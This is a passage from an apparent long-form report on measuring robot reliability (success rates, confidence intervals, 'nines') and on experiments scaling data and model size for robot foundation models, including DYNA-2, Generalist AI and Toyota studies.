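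Counting cycles matters because MTBF/A depends on speed. An arm that succeeds 99 percent of the time needs help every 20 minutes on average at 300 items an hour, but only every 80 minutes if it slows to 75, even though it is no better at handling items. A long time between assists is therefore hard to interpret without the UPH.

Both measures also need to count all the human help a robot receives. Ando, in *Deployment intelligence for physical AI*, gives the example of a robot that has few collisions but needs a trained engineer to restart it repeatedly, or an operator to rewrite its instructions after it misunderstands them. Laboratory success rates usually leave out the work of resetting the scene between trials, which a warehouse would have to pay somebody to do.

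Companies that sell working robots demand high reliability. In *The 99.9% Chasm*, an article for the warehouse-robot company Nomagic, Gonzalez points out that a robot picking 600 items an hour with 95 percent success fails 30 times an hour, and argues that a productive system needs 99.9 percent. According to *Formic's 99.98% Rule*, the robotics company Formic accepts nothing below 99.98 percent, which still means two failures a day at 10,000 daily operations. Formic therefore prefers proven sensors and components to the newest ones. Both companies gain if customers choose robots for their reliability, but the arithmetic applies to any fast station.

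### Why the bar differs between jobs

Slow robots can still be worth having. According to *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey of robot capabilities by the research group Epoch AI, robots usually take three to ten times as long as people. But a robot three times slower than a person does almost seven hours of human work if it runs 20 hours a day. In a home, a robot five times slower than its owner could lose little of its value if it works while the owner is out. Slowness also reduces the number of failures per hour. A laundry robot that folds 20 garments an hour with a 90 percent success rate leaves two for its owner to refold, whereas the packing arm with the same success rate leaves 30 problems an hour.

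Epoch AI thinks warehouse picking requires more than 99 percent reliability, but that a robot able to fold laundry and clean with better than 90 percent reliability could find a large market at around $20,000. The home robot is difficult because it has to stay that reliable when its owner buys new pans or moves the furniture.

The cost of a failure can matter more than its frequency. Suppose a dropped parcel costs 20 cents in lost time, while a broken jar costs $20 in stock, cleaning and repacking. An arm that handles 300 items an hour with 99 percent success would lose 60 cents an hour on parcels or $60 an hour on jars. To reduce the loss on jars to 60 cents an hour, it would need a 99.99 percent success rate.

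Retries raise a robot's success rate only when a failed attempt leaves the job in a state from which the robot can start again. A robot can pick up a fallen towel and try again, but it can't fix an overcooked egg. Epoch AI names cooking as a task where bad timing makes errors unrecoverable.

Injuries have to be judged separately from other failures. An arm that attempts 300 items an hour for 2,000 hours a year makes 600,000 attempts. If one attempt in a million hurt somebody, each arm would cause an injury about every 20 months, which no warehouse would accept in return for faster packing. Ando argues that a robot that fails on safety should stay out of service, however well it scores on everything else. Testing a learned policy until it meets such a limit is impractical, so engineers rely on other protection, such as fences and limits on force. Amazon's Vulcan picking robot works in a zone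 without people.

### How many trials a claim needs

A published success rate is an estimate from a limited number of rollouts. Researchers express the uncertainty as a 95 percent confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95 percent of repeated experiments. In an NVIDIA example, a robot succeeds in 63 of 70 rollouts, or 90 percent. The interval runs from 80.5 percent, the true rate at which 63 or more successes would occur only 2.5 percent of the time, to 95.9 percent, the rate at which 63 or fewer would be equally unlikely. At the packing station, each hour of the robot's work would require nearly two hours of a person's help at the bottom of that range and about 25 minutes at the top. With 1,030 rollouts and the same 90 percent success rate, the interval narrows to between 88.0 and 91.8 percent.

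Many robot tests are much smaller. Arkhangelskiy (2026), in *PhAIL*, found that 10 to 20 rollouts per condition was typical in 13 recent papers. Ten successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate as low as 72 percent, according to a table of intervals in *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026). *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) recommends about 100 rollouts to measure one success rate to within about ten percentage points. Halving that margin takes four times as many rollouts, because it shrinks with the square root of their number.

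For very reliable robots, the useful question is how high the failure rate could be when a test has produced no failures. If the true failure rate is $q$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-q)^n$, or roughly $e^{-qn}$ when $q$ is small. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives

$$q \approx \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If a robot completes $n$ trials without a failure, we can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is at most about $3/n$. A video of thirty perfect picks therefore rules out only failure rates above about 10 percent. Showing 99.9 percent reliability with the same confidence takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 trials with one failure.

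The packing arm would handle 3,000 items in ten hours. A robot that takes ten minutes to clear a table would need 500 hours, or about three weeks of continuous running, to do it 3,000 times, and someone would have to reset the table each time. This is one reason firm evidence of 99.9 percent reliability is likely to come from quick, repetitive jobs long before it comes from homes.

The $3/n$ rule also requires independent trials. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup, an operator or one continuous run. Three thousand picks of the same box in one afternoon are weak evidence of how well the robot will handle next week's stock. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* advises counting objects rather than rollouts when making a claim about unfamiliar objects. Even if an arm handles all 20 of its test items thousands of times each without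 failing, it could still fail on about 14 percent of the items in a large catalogue.

### The argument about nines

Engineers call 90 percent reliability one nine, 99 percent two nines and 99.9 percent three. A demonstration that works 90 percent of the time therefore has only one nine. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that progress is a "march of nines" in which each nine takes the same amount of work. He recalled that a faultless ride in an early Waymo car in about 2014 made him think the technology was very close. By his rough estimate, Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

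In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics*, Brooks allows at least ten years of steady improvement after a laboratory demonstration to reach 99.9 percent reliability, and ten more for each further nine. Both men are generalising from long experience rather than from measurements, and Brooks's rate may not apply to robots that learn from shared data.

The later nines are likely to be hard, though, because failures become rarer. At 90 percent reliability, engineers see about ten failures in every hundred attempts and can look for a common cause. At 99.9 percent, they see about one in a thousand attempts, and the next may be unrelated. Under the $3/n$ rule, each additional nine also takes ten times as many trials to prove. The work per nine can therefore plausibly stay constant only if developers' ability to run robots and collect failures also grows about tenfold each time. A large working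 fleet could provide that growth, which is an argument for putting robots to work early.

Each additional nine of reliability matters less for packing than for driving because packing failures cost less. Going from 90 to 99 percent saves the attendant 54 minutes an hour, while going from 99 to 99.9 percent saves less than six. If the next nine would take years of engineering, a warehouse may do better to stop at 99 percent and make each failure cheaper to fix.

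Suppose a remote worker can look through the arm's camera and correct a bad grip in 15 seconds. At 95 percent success, the 15 failures an hour take less than four minutes of human time, compared with six minutes at 99 percent success when each failure takes two minutes to fix in person. Fixing failures eight times faster saves almost as much human time as adding a nine of reliability, which cuts failures tenfold. Rintamaki's *The One Nine Thesis* forecasts that robots could handle objects at human speed with 90 percent general-purpose reliability by the end of 2026. At that reliability, the original packing station would need a full-time attendant, but the remote worker could cover it in under eight minutes an hour.

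Automatic recovery works in a similar way. Brightpick's *How Reliable Is Robotic Picking in Real Warehouse Operations?* describes a warehouse robot that first tries each pick with a small, fast neural network, which the company says succeeds more than 98 percent of the time. If that fails, a much larger VLA tries. If the VLA succeeded on half of the remaining 2 percent, the robot would reach 99 percent. The VLA might well succeed less often than usual, though, because it gets the awkward items.

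Developers of robot foundation models already sell on these terms. Physical Intelligence reports that its models run on robots that fold laundry for customers of the company Weave, and it counts the interventions per load. Including Weave's data in pretraining halved that number. Halving failures adds about 0.3 of a nine, so the robots would need a little over three such improvements to gain a full nine.

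Remote help works only if the robot detects that it needs help, and a remote worker cannot sweep up a broken jar. Karpathy objects that driverless car companies have moved the person out of sight rather than removing them, so any cost comparison should include the wages of remote staff. The arithmetic above also assumes that failures happen one at a time. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's cars sent help requests faster than its staff could answer them, and a warehouse would have the same problem if all its robot arms had to handle the same unfamiliar packaging on the same morning.

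## Experiments that add data and model size

Supporters of scaling would like to predict how much more data it would take to raise a packing arm's success rate from 95 to 99 percent. To do this, researchers train the same kind of model several times on increasing amounts of data, keep everything else the same, and measure each version's performance. If the results fall on a smooth curve, they can estimate how much the next tenfold increase in data would improve performance.

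According to *Physical AI*, an early meta-analysis of 327 papers by Sartor and Thompson found that robot performance generally improved as a power law in data, model size and computing power, and faster than performance on language tasks. But those papers covered very different tasks and measures, so the pooled trend can't predict how much another 10,000 hours of data would help one robot. Predicting that requires experiments that change one factor at a time.

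### More places or more repetitions

Lin, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, studied what training data a robot needs to do a single job in a new place or with a new object. In one job, the robot poured water from a bottle into a mug and put the bottle on a coaster. In the other, it set a computer mouse on its mat, facing forwards. People recorded demonstrations with handheld grippers, and the researchers trained separate policies for each job.

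To measure the effect of adding objects, the researchers recorded 120 demonstrations with each of 32 bottles in one place, and did the same with 32 computer mice. For each job, they trained 21 policies on between one and 32 objects, using between a thirty-second and all of the demonstrations for each object. A second series kept the object the same and varied the number of places. Every policy made 40 attempts with objects or in places that were new to it, and testers awarded up to three points for each step of the job. To keep testers from favouring a policy, the researchers drew one at random for each attempt and started all the policies from the same positions.

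With new objects, the average score passed 0.8 out of 1 after training on eight objects and 0.9 after training on 32. Extra demonstrations with the same objects soon stopped helping. For a pouring policy trained on 32 bottles, using an eighth of the demonstrations worked almost as well as using all of them. The pattern was the same when the training places varied, and halving the demonstrations per place barely reduced performance.

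The researchers concluded that a developer should collect data in about 32 places, with a different object in each, and record 50 demonstrations per place. Four people followed this plan for one afternoon to collect data on folding towels and unplugging chargers. The resulting policies succeeded about 90 percent of the time in eight new places with new objects.

The scores followed a rough power law, which helps explain why going from 90% to 99% reliability can take much more data than reaching 90%. The shortfall from a perfect score halved from about 0.2 to about 0.1 when the number of objects quadrupled from 8 to 32. If that continued, a shortfall of 0.01 would require a hundred times as many objects, or 3,200. A warehouse stocks that many products, but a person recording demonstrations in people's homes would struggle to find 3,200 different kettles. Each policy learned only one job, so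 the experiment doesn't show how much data a robot needs to learn many jobs at once.

### What pretraining saves

Developers of robot foundation models hope that training on many jobs will reduce the data needed for each new one. The Toyota Research Institute tested this in blind trials, in which evaluators did not know which policy was running. According to *Physical AI*, the institute pretrained what it calls large behavior models on many dexterous tasks, trained them further on particular tasks, and compared them with policies trained on those tasks alone. The pretrained models matched the single-task policies with a fifth to a third of the task data.

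The advantage of pretraining grew when the test conditions differed from those in training. Without post-training, the results were mixed. The study therefore supports pretraining as a way to reduce the work of teaching a robot each new job, but not as a replacement for recording demonstrations of that job. It also deserves more trust than most evidence for scaling, because the evaluators were blinded and Toyota's main business doesn't depend on the result.

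A much larger experiment appears in Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025). The company pretrained models on different subsets of 270,000 hours of recordings and then post-trained each on the same 16 sets of tasks, which included building with Lego and packing fast food. More pretraining data reduced the offline prediction error on all 16. The company fitted the formula

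$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{\alpha},$$

where $L$ is the offline error on a task after post-training, $D$ is the number of recorded trajectories in pretraining, and $D_c$ and $\alpha$ are constants fitted to the task. Rearranged as $D = D_c\,L^{-1/\alpha}$, it gives the data needed for a chosen error. Everything depends on the exponent. If $\alpha$ is 0.1, halving the error takes about a thousand times the data, not the tenfold increase that an exponent of 0.3 requires.

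Generalist AI uses the formula to predict the error on handling clothes after pretraining on a billion trajectories. That is a risky extrapolation, because the error in the formula can fall to zero. Scaling laws for language models commonly add a constant for the error that no amount of data removes. Scaling laws for robots probably need one too, since two skilled people will fold the same shirt with different movements, and no model can predict exactly which movements a recording contains.

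The company also ran blind comparisons on real robots. With only 5.6 hours of post-training data on the tasks, models with more pretraining succeeded more often. The best success rates, as high as 99 percent in some cases, came from combining the full pretraining set with more than 550 hours of task data. That is about a hundred times the task data used in the low-data test, and recording it would take one person about 14 weeks of full-time work.

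### Human video and robot recordings

By late 2025, the cheapest way to add hours of training data was first-person human video. NVIDIA (2026) trained EgoScale, a VLA for robots with dexterous hands, on more than 20,000 hours of it. The offline error fell by a roughly constant amount each time the data grew by the same factor (a log-linear relationship). *HumanScale* (2026) reached a similar conclusion with 100 to 5,000 hours.

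Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, went further by measuring success. They pretrained versions of a WAM on 100 to 50,000 hours of human video. They then post-trained each version on the same robot demonstrations, 50 for each of 50 simulated two-armed tasks, and ran 2,500 rollouts per version under each test condition. In the first design they tried, success with unfamiliar backgrounds and tabletops rose from 25 percent after 100 hours of pretraining to 58 percent after 10,000, or about 16 percentage points per tenfold increase in hours.

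They then tried a stronger design, which generates a short video of the future before choosing its movements. In the scene where the robot demonstrations had been recorded, it succeeded 88 percent of the time with no human video and between 87 and 89 percent with any amount up to 50,000 hours. With unfamiliar backgrounds, its success rate rose from 29 percent with no human video to 73 percent with 50,000 hours. Human video therefore helped the robot mainly when its surroundings changed, which suggests that such pretraining would help a robot that works in a different kitchen every day more than one in a fixed packing cell.

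Small tests on a physical robot gave similar results. Across four tasks, including folding towels and tidying a desk, the pretrained model succeeded in 35 of 40 attempts under familiar conditions, while the same model trained without human video succeeded in 23. When the researchers changed the tablecloth, the lighting or both, the pretrained model succeeded 27 times and the other model once.

Ma and colleagues also found that pretraining on 1,000 hours of human video gave better results than pretraining on 5,000 hours of real-robot recordings, in both familiar and changed scenes. If that holds elsewhere, human recordings can fill much of Goldberg's 100,000-year gap. But both versions needed robot demonstrations for post-training, and all the rollouts in this comparison were in simulation, where contact is simplest. The result is therefore little evidence of whether video can teach a robot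 how hard to squeeze a bag of crisps.

Task variety mattered here too. The researchers built two 100-hour datasets, one covering 62 tasks and the other 2,288, and expanded each in steps to the same 5,000-hour dataset. Success rose more steeply in the series that started with 62 tasks, which the researchers present as evidence for adding variety along with hours. Since both series end at the same point, the steeper rise mostly reflects a lower start. By the fitted lines, success at 100 hours with unfamiliar backgrounds was about eight points lower for the 62-task dataset.

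Data preparation also mattered. The video came from several sources, each with its own convention for describing the direction of a wrist. Converting them all to a common one raised success with unfamiliar backgrounds from 43 to 52 percent without adding data. At the rate of 16 points per tenfold increase, the same gain would otherwise take nearly four times as much data. Much of the work behind a scaling curve is therefore careful engineering of the data rather than the robot's controller.

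All these simulation results are somewhat inflated, because the researchers saved several versions of each model during training and reported whichever did best on each test. This should affect the absolute numbers more than the comparison between dataset sizes.

The Chinese retailer JD found a similar curve. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026) describes pretraining on 10, 25, 50 and 100 percent of JD's human video. According to topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames*, the full set holds more than 53,000 hours, and scores on a real robot were still rising when all of it was used.

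Data collection with handheld grippers has also reached this scale. Xiaomi Robotics' *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* is a VLA pretrained on more than 100,000 hours of gripper recordings across many places and tasks, then post-trained on over 10,000 hours from various robots. It succeeded 57.4 percent of the time on the simulated household benchmark RoboCasa365. On RoboDojo, the benchmark on which Claude Fable 5.2 reached 64.9 percent, Ma and colleagues report an average success rate of 14.4 percent for Xiaomi's model. That is twice the rate of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and about the same as the rate of Ma and colleagues' own model, which had half as many hours of human video and no gripper data. The finished models also differ in design and post-training, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of hours, but it shows that 100,000 hours doesn't guarantee reliable work on a difficult test.

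### A million hours

Dyna Robotics, whose robots already work in hotels, restaurants and laundromats, has run the largest data experiment so far. In August 2026 it announced DYNA-2, a WAM pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person human video, with no robot recordings. gmagazine gives the main figures from Dyna's technical report, *Dyna-2: A 1-Million-Hour Scaling Law for World-Action Models*.

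Dyna trained versions of its model on 1,000, 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000 hours of video. Each dataset contained all of the smaller ones, and each source of video kept the same share, so a difference between two versions could not come from a change in the kind of video. Dyna then post-trained every version on 14 tasks, with at most ten hours of robot data per task. The tasks used three kinds of robot, one of them with five-fingered hands.

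The table shows two offline errors. Dyna measured one on human recordings held out of training and the other on recordings of robots doing 39 tasks, before any training on robots. The remaining columns come from physical robots after post-training. The mean is a normalised score, which is not quite a success rate.

| Hours of human video | Error on human recordings | Error on robot recordings | Mean score, 14 tasks | Turning a lockbox key | Untwisting a bottle cap | Fetching a drink |
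|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.062 | 0.180 | 20% | 0% | 10% | 58% |
| 10,000 | 0.057 | 0.174 | 28% | 0% | 10% | 75% |
| 100,000 | 0.056 | 0.124 | 45% | 0% | 40% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.054 | 0.117 | 53% | 90% | 50% | 83% |

The mean rose at every step, which is good evidence that human video helps robots even at this scale. The last step is less impressive because most of its gain came from the lockbox task. If the mean weights all 14 tasks equally, the lockbox's jump from 0 to 90 percent added 6.4 of the 8 points, and the other 13 tasks gained only about two points on average from 900,000 additional hours.

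Supporters of scaling can cite the lockbox result as evidence that a robot may fail completely at every smaller scale and then succeed, so a failure today is weak evidence of what more data will do. But the lockbox is one task out of 14, and Dyna has not shown which ability the model gained or whether other tasks will have similar thresholds.

Dyna also tested whether video helps without estimates of the hand movements in it. It kept 50,000 hours of labelled video and added up to 50,000 hours without labels, which the model used only to predict what would happen next. The error on robot recordings fell from 0.340 to 0.120, while the error on human recordings rose slightly. This suggests that learning how scenes change helps a model transfer from human hands to robot grippers, a point in favour of WAMs. Unlabelled video also takes less work to prepare.

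Dyna designed, ran and scored these tests itself and has released neither the model nor the data, as topicqueue points out. Outsiders could repeat part of the work, because 27 of the 39 robot tasks come from a public dataset. The company also advertises a stronger result than its average. Dyna Robotics (2026) describes success rising from 20 percent to between 80 and 90 percent on "high-precision manufacturing tasks", but topicqueue traces that figure to a single task.

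### Extending the DYNA-2 curve to 99 percent

For the error on human recordings, Dyna fitted the power law

$$E(D) = 0.0691\,D^{-0.0184},$$

where $D$ is the number of hours. A thousandfold increase in data multiplies the error by $1000^{-0.0184} \approx 0.88$, a reduction of about 12 percent. Over the same range, the mean score on robots rose from 20 to 53 percent. An engineer who saw only the error curve would conclude that the extra data had been almost worthless. Halving the error would take roughly $10^{16}$ times as much data, which no one could ever record.

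The score curve looks more useful, but extending it to 99 percent gives an absurd answer as well. A score can't exceed 100 percent, so a straight line through the scores eventually fails. Statisticians usually convert a proportion $s$ to its log-odds,

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s},$$

which can rise without limit. The four scores become −1.39, −0.94, −0.20 and 0.12, an average gain of 0.50 for each tenfold increase in data. A score of 99 percent has log-odds of 4.60. Getting there from 0.12 would take

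$$\frac{4.60 - 0.12}{0.50} \approx 9$$

more factors of ten, or $10^{15}$ hours. Everyone on Earth would have to record every waking hour for about 20 years.

Dyna held post-training fixed, so this experiment does not show that 99 percent is out of reach. It measures what pretraining adds when a robot gets no more than ten hours of practice at each task. A company preparing a robot for a customer would record more demonstrations, correct the robot's mistakes and let it learn from its own attempts. Generalist AI's 99 percent peaks came with more than 550 hours of task data. In other evaluations, Dyna reports a 99.9 percent task success rate for both DYNA-2 and its predecessor, DYNA-1, though the two differed in how often the finished work met a customer's quality standard.

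The average also combines tasks that behave differently, so a smooth line through it doesn't describe any of them. Fetching a drink stopped improving at 83 percent, the bottle cap task was still improving, and the lockbox task showed no trend to extrapolate until the last step.

The calculation could also overestimate the gains from pretraining alone. Without the lockbox, the last tenfold increase added about two points, much less than the 0.50 in log-odds used in the extrapolation. Together, the figures suggest that more human video gives a robot a better starting point, but that most of the improvement from there to 99 percent has to come from work on the particular job.

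### Larger models

More data helps only if the model is large enough to learn from it. Generalist AI compared models with one, six and seven billion parameters on a long task that it had kept out of training. The smallest model's offline error soon stopped falling during pretraining, while the larger models kept improving. The company calls this ossification, a term from language-model research, where the effect has appeared in models about a hundred times smaller. It concludes that learning physical skills requires a larger minimum model size than learning language.

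That conclusion is plausible but rests on three sizes of one company's model. Today's common VLAs, such as π0 with about 3 billion parameters, fall in the untested range between the two smallest sizes. Researchers have gone further in driving, where vehicle fleets record data as they operate. *Physical AI* describes a study of 500,000 hours of driving, in which Baniodeh and colleagues found that the best model size grows 1.5 times as fast as the dataset. Nobody has established a comparable rule for robots that handle objects.

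Another way to add size is to enlarge only a VLA's backbone, the part that understands images and language. In *ScaleVLA*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026) connected the same movement-generating network to backbones of between 2 billion and 552 billion parameters. They left the backbones unchanged and trained only the movement-generating network, with the same demonstrations and the same amount of training each time. The table gives success rates in percent on two sets of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark.

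| Tasks and demonstrations per task | 2 billion | 8 billion | 32 billion | 552 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, 5 demonstrations | 39.4 | 60.6 | 61.2 | 77.4 |
| Goal, 50 demonstrations | 85.6 | 88.6 | 95.2 | 95.4 |
| Long, 5 demonstrations | 24.0 | 40.0 | 37.6 | 62.2 |
| Long, 50 demonstrations | 82.4 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 86.8 |

The largest backbone helped most when demonstrations were scarce. With 50 demonstrations per task, the smaller backbones performed as well or nearly as well. A large model trained on the web can therefore replace some robot data, as one would expect from Tedrake's argument about starting from existing models.

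Size alone may not explain the gain. In simulated kitchens with 100 demonstrations per task, backbones from 2 to 32 billion parameters all succeeded between 43 and 46 percent of the time, so a sixteenfold increase in parameters made little difference. The 552-billion-parameter backbone reached 55 percent, but three other differences could have contributed. It is a DeepSeek model, whereas the others come from the Qwen and NVIDIA Cosmos families, it uses only a fraction of its parameters on each token, and it received more than twice as many tokens per observation.

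The researchers tested a real two-armed robot on picking up a phone charger, passing it from one gripper to the other and plugging it in. The 2-billion-parameter version succeeded in 4 of 10 attempts and the largest version in 9. If the two were equally good, a gap this wide would arise by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the result is only suggestive. A version built on the backbone of π0.5, which is small but had already trained on large amounts of robot data, succeeded in 8 of 10. When the researchers moved the charger or the power strip to unusual positions, the 2-billion-parameter version succeeded in 5 of 15 attempts, the largest in 8 and the π0.5-based version in 7. Web-scale pretraining and robot pretraining may be partly interchangeable.

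The largest version needed four data-centre graphics cards instead of one and took about twice as long to compute each chunk of movements in simulation. It still finished sooner on the real robot because it spent less time fumbling at the socket, but its typical successful attempt took 114 seconds.

### From offline error to dropped items

NVIDIA reports that lower offline error in EgoScale correlated strongly with better performance on real robots, and Generalist AI reports that its offline trends carried over to its blind trials. Both findings come from models that improved as data was added, and any two measures that improve with scale will correlate, whether or not one predicts the other. A harder test would be to use offline error to pick the better of two models that differ in something other than scale.

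Lin and colleagues found that offline error often failed to match real performance, so they ran more than 15,000 real rollouts. *Physical AI* cites an earlier study, robomimic, in which the version of a policy with the lowest offline error did significantly worse than the version that succeeded most often. In the charger experiment, the smallest and largest backbones had similar offline errors, yet one succeeded less than half as often as the other.

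DYNA-2 shows that the choice of recordings used to measure error also matters. As the data grew from 10,000 to 100,000 hours, the mean score on robots made its largest jump, from 28 to 45 percent. Error on robot recordings fell by 29 percent, while error on human recordings fell by only 2 percent. Offline error on the right kind of recording may therefore be a useful guide to performance on robots, but four data points from one company can't prove it.

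Offline error is weakly linked to task success, partly because it averages over every movement in a recording. Most movements carry the gripper through empty air, where an error of a few millimetres is harmless. Success depends on the few moments when the gripper meets the object, and these barely affect the average.

Errors also accumulate when a robot runs on its own. In an offline test, each prediction starts from a situation that a person reached, but a working robot has to continue from its own mistakes, which may put it in positions that no demonstration covered. Ross and Bagnell proved in 2010 that a policy that errs with probability $\epsilon$ at each step of the demonstrator's path can incur an extra loss proportional to $\epsilon T^2$ over a job of $T$ steps. In the worst case, doubling the length of a job quadruples the extra loss for the same offline error.

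Generalist AI's measurements also suggest that a developer who chooses pretraining data by offline error alone could reject a useful mixture. The company compared eight pretraining datasets from different suppliers using offline error and reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, which increases when a model proposes movements unlike the recorded ones. One mixture had the highest offline error on two of three groups of tasks, but also the best reverse Kullback–Leibler result on two of the three. The company thinks models with this combination may be better suited to learning from their own attempts later.

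Commercial interest is strongest in the experiments with the largest datasets. Generalist AI and Dyna use their scaling curves to raise money or sell robots, Xiaomi is promoting its own model, and NVIDIA sells the chips that scaling requires. Several ScaleVLA researchers work for the robot maker Galbot. University groups have run more transparent experiments, but Ma and colleagues, who published their data and code, stopped at 50,000 hours of data, a twentieth of Dyna's total.

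*Physical AI* recommends a stricter test, in which researchers fit a curve to small runs and predict the result of a larger one before seeing it. The DYNA-2 figures allow a rough version of this test after the fact. A log-odds line through the first three mean scores across 14 tasks predicts about 58 percent at a million hours, fairly close to the actual 53. But a customer might want only one task, and the prediction for a single task can be far off. For the lockbox, the first three results predict 0 percent, but the robot turned the key 90 percent of the time.

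## Experiments where more data helped little

Most of the experiments so far added recordings of one broad kind and left the rest of the training unchanged. Developers in a hurry also pool existing recordings from robots with different arms, cameras and control software. Others need a robot to do a single job more precisely. In both situations, extra data has sometimes helped little and occasionally made performance worse.

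### Pooling data from different robots

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual-Language-Action Model Scaling*, pretrained the same VLA on four datasets of increasing size. The smallest came only from Open X-Embodiment, a public collection of recordings from many laboratories and robot arms. They then added recordings from other real robots, then from simulation, and finally recordings that describe movements as joint angles instead of gripper positions. Each version got the same post-training, with five demonstrations per task in LIBERO and 50 per task in RoboCasa's simulated kitchens. The table gives success rates in percent.

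| Pretraining data | LIBERO | RoboCasa |
|---|---|---|
| No robot data | 81.9 | 45.1 |
| Open X-Embodiment | 86.4 | 54.7 |
| Plus other real robots | 84.0 | 48.8 |
| Plus simulation | 83.7 | 49.6 |
| Plus joint-angle recordings | 84.5 | 50.0 |

Every pretrained version beat the one without robot data, but none of the larger mixtures matched Open X-Embodiment alone. In the simulated kitchens, the full mixture kept only about half the gain.

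The team also ran blind trials on a real robot arm. It split the models into groups, typically of four to eight, replaced their names with aliases and shuffled each group's trials into one queue, so the operator didn't know which model was running. Pretraining again helped, but adding simulated recordings lowered the scores for stacking bowls, filling a drawer and wiping a board. Each model had only ten trials per task, so chance may explain some of these differences.

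Several popular training techniques made no clear difference. The researchers tried randomly hiding camera views or joint readings during pretraining, which is meant to keep a model from relying too heavily on one input. They also tried training the movement-generating part first and then the whole model. All six combinations averaged between 84.0 and 85.8 percent on LIBERO, and skipping the first stage gave the best result.

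How a model represents movement mattered more than the amount of data. A recording can describe a movement relative to the room or to the gripper, and only the description relative to the gripper stays the same when the robot's base or camera moves. In RoboCasa, pretraining added 4.9 points when the model predicted positions relative to where the gripper was at the start of each chunk of actions. With the other three representations, the change ranged from a loss of 0.1 points to a gain of 3.4.

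The experiment is stronger evidence against careless pooling than against scaling. It used one model size and a short training schedule. The pretraining run described in the paper drew about 61 million samples from a full mixture of about 180 million recorded moments, or about one sample for every three moments. If every mixture had the same schedule, each added dataset left less training time for the data that had helped most.

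Other results suggest that developers can reduce the harm. *VLAFlow* (2026) compared training methods on about 5,000 hours of mixed robot data. Training on movements alone tended to make a model worse at new tasks, and adding training on language and on predicting future states reduced the damage. Kadam and Parsa list further remedies, including a shared physical description of movement and learned labels that identify the robot behind each recording. They also report that data from other robots and places was important to π0.5's performance in unfamiliar homes. In *Human-to-Robot Transfer via Bridging Representation and Action Space in VLAs* (2026), a robot's success rate at turning parcels the right way round was 64 percent with robot data alone, 72 percent after pretraining on human and robot recordings together, and 78 percent when that pretraining also tied movements to the geometry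 of the scene.

### Variety that helps and variety that hurts

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is Diversity All You Need for Scalable Robotic Manipulation?*, avoided the problem of mixed robots by using AgiBot World, a dataset of more than a million recordings from one type of robot. They built three pretraining sets, each a tenth the size of the full dataset. One covered few settings, one covered only the tasks most relevant to the tests, and one took a tenth of the recordings of every task. They then post-trained the model from each set to wipe a table, fold shorts, pour water and make a sandwich.

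On a real robot, average scores out of 1 were 0.33 after training on data with few settings, 0.36 with few tasks and 0.46 with a little of everything. The broad set scored highest even though fewer of its recordings contained the tested skills, 59 percent against 71 percent. When the researchers added distracting objects or changed the surroundings, variety of settings mattered more than variety of skills. This agrees with the earlier finding by Lin, Hu and colleagues that new places and objects help more than repetitions.

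Variety among the people giving demonstrations hurt performance. If two operators move a cup along the same path but one works twice as fast, their recordings pair the same camera image with different chunks of movement. Every chunk has the same number of movements, so the slower operator's ends halfway along the path when the faster operator's reaches the end. The model has to learn both, although the difference is irrelevant to how to move the cup.

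Shi and colleagues trained a small extra network to predict the typical speed for each situation, then stretched or compressed every chunk to match. They did not standardize the path, because a robot can validly go around an obstacle on either side. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, about the same gain as they got from using 2.5 times as much pretraining data. The correction would not suit a task such as table tennis, where speed is part of the skill.

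In one study, pretraining on a variety of robots turned out to be unnecessary. The study compared a model pretrained on Open X-Embodiment, which included the robot types used in the tests, with the same design pretrained only on AgiBot's robot. After post-training, the single-robot model did better on four of five real tasks, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.38. This shows that one robot can be enough, but it doesn't show that using several is harmful, because the two datasets also differ in quality. Several of the researchers work for AgiBot, which makes the robot and collected the single-robot data.

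The same researchers also found that performance improved slowly with more data. Pretraining on 100,000, 250,000 and a million recordings gave average scores of 0.47, 0.53 and 0.58. Their fitted power law has an exponent of only 0.08, so halving the remaining shortfall would take about 5,800 times as much data.

Their paper also cites a well-known claim that removing a large dataset called DROID improved OpenVLA, an open VLA from 2024, but *OpenVLA* (2024) does not contain that result. DROID has recordings from 564 scenes in 52 buildings, so its variety should have been useful. OpenVLA's developers gave DROID a tenth of the training mixture, but the model's accuracy on those recordings stayed low, so they dropped DROID for the last third of training as a precaution. They published no comparison with a version that kept it, and they suggested that a larger model or a larger share of DROID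 might be needed. DROID was also part of the Open X-Embodiment data that worked best for Wang, Zheng and colleagues.

### Five kinds of added data

The largest controlled comparison, from the Toyota Research Institute, is *A Systematic Study of Data Modalities and Strategies for Co-training* by Lin, Arora and colleagues. Starting with 523 hours of recordings from their own robots, they tested the effect of adding five other kinds of data, training 89 policies and running 58,000 rollouts in simulation and 2,835 on real robots. They also varied when in training the extra data was used, because data that helps early can be useless later.

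| Added data | Effect on new tasks and changed conditions |
|---|---|
| Images paired with text | Helped, both early and late in training |
| Written descriptions of the robot recordings | Helped, but only early |
| Recordings from other robots | Helped, mostly early |
| First-person human video | Helped when paired with written descriptions |
| Robot movements converted into discrete codes | No significant gain |

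Training on human video converted into movement codes, without descriptions, seemed to help at first. The researchers suspected that those models were just getting more training, so they compared two policies that both trained on all the robot data, one of which had an extra stage on the video codes. The extra stage did not improve results, and video codes helped only when robot data were scarce. *EgoStudy* (2026) reached a related conclusion, that human video helps mainly when it is varied and has detailed descriptions that match the movements.

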